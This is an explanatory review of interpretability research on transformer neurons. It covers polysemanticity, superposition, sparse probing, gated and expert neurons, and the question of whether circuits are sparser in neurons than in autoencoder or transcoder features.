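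One of the researchers checked whether small activations concealed other features by studying a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to one neuron, but the result matched the researchers' impression of other neurons. They concluded that SoLU probably makes some features easier to see and hides others, making them even harder to find.

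The researchers later added a warning about the ratings, which reflect only strong firings. Further experiments made them doubt that a neuron's strong firings are a good guide to its weaker ones, particularly in a model designed to have clean strong activations. In the small ReLU networks, too, the strongest firings made mixed neurons look pure.

### One active neuron at a time

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested the extreme case of activation sparsity by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can be a pattern over several neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

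For example, suppose four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each one determines the next token. The model has a single neuron that either fires or doesn't, and the model predicts the next token from that alone.

| Neuron fires on | Loss when it fires | Loss when it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | ln 3 = 1.10 | 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.69 |

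The monosemantic neuron fires half as often but gives a higher loss, because it leaves three possibilities open most of the time. Training to predict the next token therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The same pressure exists in any layer with fewer neurons than useful features.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a trained layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

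### Sparse probing

Ordinary language models contain both kinds of neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for them in seven Pythia models, which use GELU and have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron carries most of the information about that property.

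The researchers searched the early layers for neurons that detect 21 compound words, such as "social security". Many neurons seemed almost perfect, firing on the whole phrase but not on either word in other combinations. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. For "social security", adding up the activations of three such neurons separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked, as superposition would predict.

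The weights of the early layers also suggest that sparse firing can be a by-product of superposition, contrary to the original hope that sparser neurons would be easier to interpret. Neurons in these layers tend to combine large incoming weights with strongly negative biases, which filter out weak interference from other features. A more negative bias also makes a neuron fire less often.

In the middle layers, some neurons appeared to have one meaning. One responded to French text, and another fired on the word "return" only in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and 0.2% in the largest, and hardly changed the loss on other text.

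Gurnee and colleagues still don't claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic, because a rare second meaning is easy to miss. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers and scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the test data, but titles accounted for fewer than half of all its firings. Most of the other firings were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen counterexamples to affect the score.

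### Negative activations

In a gated layer with SiLU, the gate and the up-projection can each be positive or negative, and an activation can be useful in any of the four sign combinations. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that shows examples of each combination. They ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on about 20 million tokens and examined a neuron in its last layer whose output vector raises the score of "again". The activations in the table are invented, with a gate pre-activation of 2 or −1 and an up-projection of 3 or −3.

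| Gate | Up-projection | Example activation | Share of tokens | Text with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 5.3 | (15% with the row below) | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Positive | −0.8 | (15% with the row above) | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | −5.3 | 67.7% | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | 0.8 | 17.3% | Where "again" fits, as after "once" |

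The last row is the easiest to interpret, but most methods would overlook it. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a negative gate usually gives a small activation, which a list of the neuron's largest activations would leave out. A researcher who counted the neuron as active only when its gate was positive would class these cases as inactive.

The researchers picked this one neuron because they expected it to be interpretable. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, an earlier study of 12 models, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also found a way that gating can make neurons more precise. In most neurons, the gate and up-projection vectors are nearly at right angles, yet in several of the neurons they examined closely, both vectors detect the same concept. This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both resemble a third. For example,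 (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). If the input's dot products with both vectors must be positive, the neuron's strong positive activations are restricted to a quarter of the plane instead of half.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* gives broader evidence that negative values matter. The researchers selected the 1% of neurons in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution, and set only their negative pre-activations to zero, as ReLU does. This sharply reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B at identifying which of two sentences is grammatical.

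For comparison, they did the same to the most normally distributed neurons, and in Llama had to include 40% of each layer to raise perplexity by the same amount. This left grammar largely unaffected, but errors on eight other tests, mostly of science and commonsense reasoning, rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the selected 1%. The damage to grammar with the selected 1% is therefore not just a result of the model getting worse overall.

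One neuron in a Pythia model suggests that negative values might help distinguish similar inputs. Of the ten pairs of similar inputs that it separated most strongly, eight had two negative pre-activations of different sizes. GELU brings a very negative value close to zero but leaves a mildly negative one clearly below zero, so the difference is still available to the next step. ReLU would turn both into zero. The results show how these particular models use negative values, but ReLU models learn grammar without them.

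### Neurons inside experts

Elhage and colleagues predicted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features might share neurons less in a mixture-of-experts model. If a neuron requires computation only when its expert is in use, the model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, so more features can have their own neuron.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction on small artificial models. The researchers gave 100 features to a dense model with 20 hidden dimensions and to models that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Models with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. The dense model had a lower loss, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

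Chaudhari and colleagues call the models with experts more monosemantic, but they mean only that features overlap less. The models' hidden layers have no activation function and so no privileged basis, which means nothing makes a feature line up with a single neuron. The experiment supports the prediction about superposition but doesn't show whether individual neurons are easier to interpret.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used sparse probes to test neurons in 12 full-sized language models for 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text. Single neurons in experts predicted the concepts much better than single neurons in dense models. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters doesn't explain the result. Models that used a smaller share of their experts also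 tended to score higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

However, the comparison favours the experts in two ways. The researchers reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it. Half the original examples contained the concept, but routing can change that proportion. Their score, F1, combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A probe that always predicts the concept is present scores 0.67 on balanced data and 0.95 if 90% of the tokens have the concept. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data after routing, the router's selection of tokens may explain part of the neurons' apparent clarity.

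Herbst and colleagues suggest studying whole experts instead of neurons, and give the example of an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) proposes a router that favours experts with more interpretable activations, which would make interpretability part of the model's design.

### What firing counts can rule out

Suppose a neuron fires on a share p of tokens and a feature is present on a share q. Then at most q/p of the neuron's firings can fall on the feature, and the neuron can detect at most p/q of the feature's occurrences. If 2% of the text is French and a neuron fires on 10% of tokens, at least 80% of its firings are on text that isn't French. If it fires on 0.5%, it misses at least three-quarters of the French. Firing frequency can therefore rule out an explanation of a neuron but can't confirm one, because a neuron may fire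 as often as a feature appears, but on entirely different tokens.

Records of which neurons fire together are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues consider a group of neurons that jointly identify athletes. If only one fires for each athlete, the neurons probably divide athletes by sport. If several fire for the same athlete, the cause could be superposition, or each neuron might represent a simpler property, such as being alive, being female or playing football. Firing records alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

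To find out what a neuron responds to, someone has to read examples of the text on which it fires. If 100 randomly chosen firings all fit one description, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the neuron's firings don't. But if a second meaning accounts for one firing in a thousand, a sample of that size would miss it about 90% of the time. Choosing the strongest firings instead makes a neuron that responds to several things look more specialized than it is. In models with GELU or SiLU, the sample also has to include negative values.

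The models that Cetin and colleagues trained with eight L1 penalties would allow a cleaner test than SoLU did of whether sparser neurons are easier to interpret. These models share a design but differ in how many neurons fire, and they have no added LayerNorm between the neurons and the layer's output. Raters could judge randomly chosen firings from each model without knowing its penalty.

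## Circuits in Llama 3.1: whether neurons are a sparse basis for explanation

To explain why a model gave an answer, a researcher has to find the neurons that affected it and work out what each responds to. The usual aim is a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Many researchers stopped building circuits from neurons because they expected to need far too many. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for verbs that agree with their subjects. This result does not follow from activation sparsity, because Llama uses SiLU and its neurons almost never output exactly zero.

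### Autoencoder features as the alternative

Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which convert an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the vector from the list. Each entry stands for one feature with its own direction, and the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the directions whose entries are not zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, describes this as a form of dictionary learning, a standard method for expressing dense vectors as sparse combinations of unknown vectors. The rebuilt vector differs somewhat from the original, and this difference, called the error term, is a part of the model's computation that no feature explains.

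Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) argue in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of extremely many neurons, which counts against neurons as a sparse basis for explanation. Measurements in *RelP* by Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) seemed to support this. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

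### Keeping the top neurons and averaging the rest

Arora and colleagues used the same kind of task, from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues. The benchmark pairs sentence openings that differ in whether one noun is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". The measure m is the model's score for the right verb form ("have") minus its score for the wrong one ("has").

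They first gave every neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much its activation affects m. If a neuron's activation is a on the original sentence and a′ on the counterpart, the score is

score = (a − a′) × (slope of m with respect to the activation)

averaged over 300 sentence pairs. They kept the k neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activation, and ran the model on 40 new pairs. They then did the reverse, averaging the circuit and leaving everything else alone. Two ratios describe the outcome:

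faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m with only the circuit averaged − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the value of m when all the neurons are averaged. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If m is 1.2 with only the circuit averaged, completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

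The test makes small circuits easier to find in two ways. It leaves the attention layers running, so the circuit has to account only for what the neurons contribute. Averages over similar sentences also preserve what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit needs to supply only the information that distinguishes singular from plural.

### Why earlier counts were so high

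According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons mistakenly treated each entry of the MLP layer's output vector as a neuron, although the activation function acts on the hidden layer. When Arora and colleagues used hidden activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

Circuits built from hidden activations were smaller than circuits built from MLP output entries, partly because each neuron writes to many output entries. For example, restoring the effect of a neuron with the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5) takes one hidden activation but four output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron writes to a vector of 4,096 entries. The hidden-activation circuits were smaller even though the hidden layer has more candidates, with 14,336 neurons. Hidden activations also had more extreme attribution scores, so fewer of them add up to the same effect. The highest-scoring output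 entries were almost all in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread through the whole model.

For this first comparison, Arora and colleagues estimated slopes with integrated gradients, moving each activation from a′ to a in ten steps and averaging the slope along the way. Autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when they switched to relevance patching (RelP), which they had developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues.

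### How RelP assigns credit

RelP replaces each nonlinear step in the model with a simpler one that gives the same output on the current sentence. It then computes the slopes in a single backward pass.

| Step | Ordinary calculation | Part that RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Divide the vector by its root mean square | The divisor |
| SiLU | z × logistic(z) | logistic(z) |
| Attention | Weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | The weights |

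At z = −1.28, for instance, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its slope is zero. An ordinary gradient would assign no credit to the gate's inputs, even though the gate affects the output. RelP fixes the logistic factor at 0.22, so the slope is 0.22, and multiplying it by −1.28 gives the full −0.28.

In a gated layer, the credits would still add up to twice the activation. With a gate pre-activation of 2 and an up-projection of 3, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3, or about 5.3. A gradient calculation assigns all 5.3 to the gate and another 5.3 to the up-projection. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication, so the credits again add up to the activation.

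Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to choose which neurons to keep, then tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching features from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Each unit in this count is a neuron at one token position, so the same neuron can count more than once. For a six-token opening, Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.75 million such units, and the circuit keeps roughly one in 14,000.

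Because the test uses the original model, a poor attribution method can make a circuit look too large but never too small. The true minimum for neurons may be below 200. The minimum for autoencoder features may also be lower than measured, so the tie between them might not hold with better methods. RelP's advantage may be specific to small units. On a benchmark that ranks whole attention heads and MLP layers, it had an average error of 0.08, the same as an older, simpler gradient method.

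The comparison somewhat favored the autoencoders by letting a circuit of features include the error terms, which carry everything the features miss. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found in Pythia-70M that removing the error terms of autoencoders trained on the residual stream severely damaged performance. Arora and colleagues argue for using neurons mainly because they have no error term and don't require training an autoencoder. But they tested only a few published sets of autoencoders. The ones for Llama had eight times as many features as the vector they reconstructed had dimensions, and a better set might give smaller circuits.

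### Unpaired sentences, Gemma 2 and connections

Most behaviours do not come with matched sentence pairs, so Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring without the counterpart sentence, using zero in place of a′. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than the other parts of the model they tried, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. Both findings held when they set the excluded neurons to zero instead of their averages, so the findings do not depend on what the averages preserve. However, the sentences still came from the same four templates, and the test still measured a choice between two forms of one verb.

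In the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, circuits built from hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those built from output entries. Arora and colleagues describe Gemma's neurons as competitive with autoencoder features, a slightly weaker result than in Llama. For the smaller model, they tried autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and circuit size hardly differed between them.

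The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have about 500,000 possible connections, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They call this a tenth of the candidates, but it is a fifth. A person could read through 200 neurons in a few days, but not 100,000 connections. They acknowledge that even the neurons are too many to interpret easily.

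### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers at Anthropic had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found separate groups of learned features for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. Arora and colleagues used 50 such questions to look for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and picked 23 that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these 23 into six groups and multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4.

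| Group | Number of neurons | Example of a description |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston |
| Texas | 2 | (none given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Changing any group except "State" changed the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons led the model to name a different state's capital. Scaling a single neuron from the "Say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") on more than half of the questions in the dataset.

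This is good evidence that some individual neurons have a recognisable causal role, but weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is understandable, because the six groups leave out 234 of the 257 neurons. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons by hand because they were active in every circuit, at many token positions, and seemed to carry no information about the task. Seven of the 12 appear in a later test, which traced how the model infers a user's gender. Several of these seven have attribution scores of around 10%, among the highest in that test, so a neuron can evidently have a large effect on an answer without helping to explain it.

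The descriptions can also miss what a neuron does in a circuit. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found neurons that affected the answer mainly when it ended in a particular digit. One such neuron identified sums ending in 7 almost perfectly, but its description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about presidents and historical timelines. In the agreement circuit, one neuron's negative activations mark plural subjects in English, and its positive ones seem to mark Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". This neuron had one of the largest effects on agreement at the position of the subject noun, so a neuron can be causally important without having a single meaning.

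### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" for three different properties of a network.

| Property | What one counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse activity | Neurons active on a token | 29 of 5,632 per layer in the model that Cetin and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty |
| Sparse causes | Neurons that matter for one behaviour | About 200 for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B |
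| Sparse weights | Weights that are not zero | About 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, described below |

A small set of neurons can account for a particular behavior even when many neurons are active. When Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed the weakest activations in Llama 3.1 8B, they had to keep about 48% to preserve its accuracy on a range of tasks. For a six-token sentence, that is about 1.3 million activations, compared with 200 in the agreement circuit. Most of the 1.3 million presumably have functions unrelated to agreement, or have the same effect for "secretary" as for "secretaries".

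A neuron can belong to a circuit without being active, so a list of the neurons that fire on a sentence can miss part of the circuit. Suppose a neuron is inactive after plural subjects, fires after singular ones, and raises the score of "has". In a sentence with a plural subject, it adds nothing to the output. But setting its activation to its average value would turn it on and push the model towards the wrong verb, so the circuit has to include it.

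Sparse activity also does not guarantee that only a few neurons cause a particular answer. With 29 active neurons in each of 28 layers, a token has about 800 active neurons, and an answer might depend on nearly all of them, at several token positions. Sparse weights do not guarantee it either, since a thousand neurons with two connections each could all contribute to one answer.

### Models with few weights

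In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They also made activations mildly sparse, with one in four nonzero, which is much denser than T5's activations.

For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss when everything outside the circuit was set to its average. The circuits in their weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They measured size by the number of connections, so part of the reduction may come from having fewer connections between a similar number of neurons. If ten neurons feed ten others, for example, a dense model has 100 connections between them,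 while a weight-sparse model may have only ten.

Some of the circuits are small. One model uses 12 units and 9 connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal.

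Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should dilute the average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, which only compares the circuit with the model on examples of the same task.

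Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because many of their neurons die in training. Their circuits for harder tasks still contain units with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike in dense models.

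Removing weights after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compared circuits in vision transformers before and after pruning. In one model, circuits contained 7.3% of the attention heads and MLP units before pruning, and 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more in the pruned versions. In a larger model, circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights after pruning but more units on average. The most heavily pruned models had lost almost all their accuracy, so they are a poor guide to how a working sparse model behaves.

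### Eight active neurons per layer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted neuron activity instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, has 8,192 neurons per layer and keeps only the eight most active on each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, they found a circuit of 50 neurons or fewer that reproduced at least 95% of the probability of the model's predicted word. The median was 12 neurons.

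Such a small model might need few neurons for each prediction anyway, so a comparison with dense models is more informative. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the neuron's strongest activations, then used it to guess which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Eight active neurons per layer | 0.866 |
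| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 |

This is better evidence than the SoLU ratings that sparser activity can make neurons easier to interpret, because the model has no added LayerNorm that could bring back suppressed features. But passages with strong activations were more likely to be chosen for the test, so the test may still miss weaker second meanings. The model also had far more neurons than is normal for a transformer of its width. With eight active neurons and a layer twice as wide, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, even though the researchers regularly reset inactive ones during training.

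### Comparing neurons with transcoders

The most direct reply to Arora and colleagues is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026), which examines what learned features add to neurons. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a wider set of features, only a few of which are active.

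They counted each gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. For strong activations with a positive gate, the neuron roughly multiplies g · x by u · x, and

(g · x)(u · x) = ¼ [((g + u) · x)² − ((g − u) · x)²]

so large positive values occur when x lies along g + u, and large negative ones when it lies along g − u. The two directions are nearly at right angles, which would explain how one neuron can respond to plural subjects with one sign and to foreign verbs with the other.

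In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features were close copies of single neurons, with similar incoming and outgoing weights. These copies were rare in early layers but made up about half of all feature activations in late layers. They were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, and a little under half of those were copies.

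A feature that disappears when the training is repeated may reflect the transcoder more than the model. This supports Arora and colleagues' preference for neurons, at least in late layers. However, the share of copies varies between transcoders. In those that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves for this test, copies made up only 13–25% of feature activations.

The researchers also replaced an MLP layer with its most active neurons, about 50 per token, and compared the result with a transcoder. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layer did badly at first. After they trained a linear correction for its output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was still less accurate. The argument that neurons leave no reconstruction error therefore applies only to the full set, and here the researchers needed extra training to compensate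 for the error left by a small selection. On another test, which measures how much of a prediction a traced circuit accounts for, some published transcoders did better than neurons.

Transcoders were better than neurons at representing specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then checked whether each one's strongest activation fell on the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%.

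The strongest activations of neurons and transcoder features were about equally easy to interpret. In samples that included activations of all strengths, neurons were noticeably harder to interpret than features. A feature that copied a neuron typically fired only about a third as often as the neuron, so it left out many of the neuron's activations.

In one example, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". In the layer examined, the model used three neurons that each had several meanings, and no single neuron stood for the colour. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded only to "red". A neuron circuit would correctly list all three neurons, but their separate descriptions would not show what they represent together.
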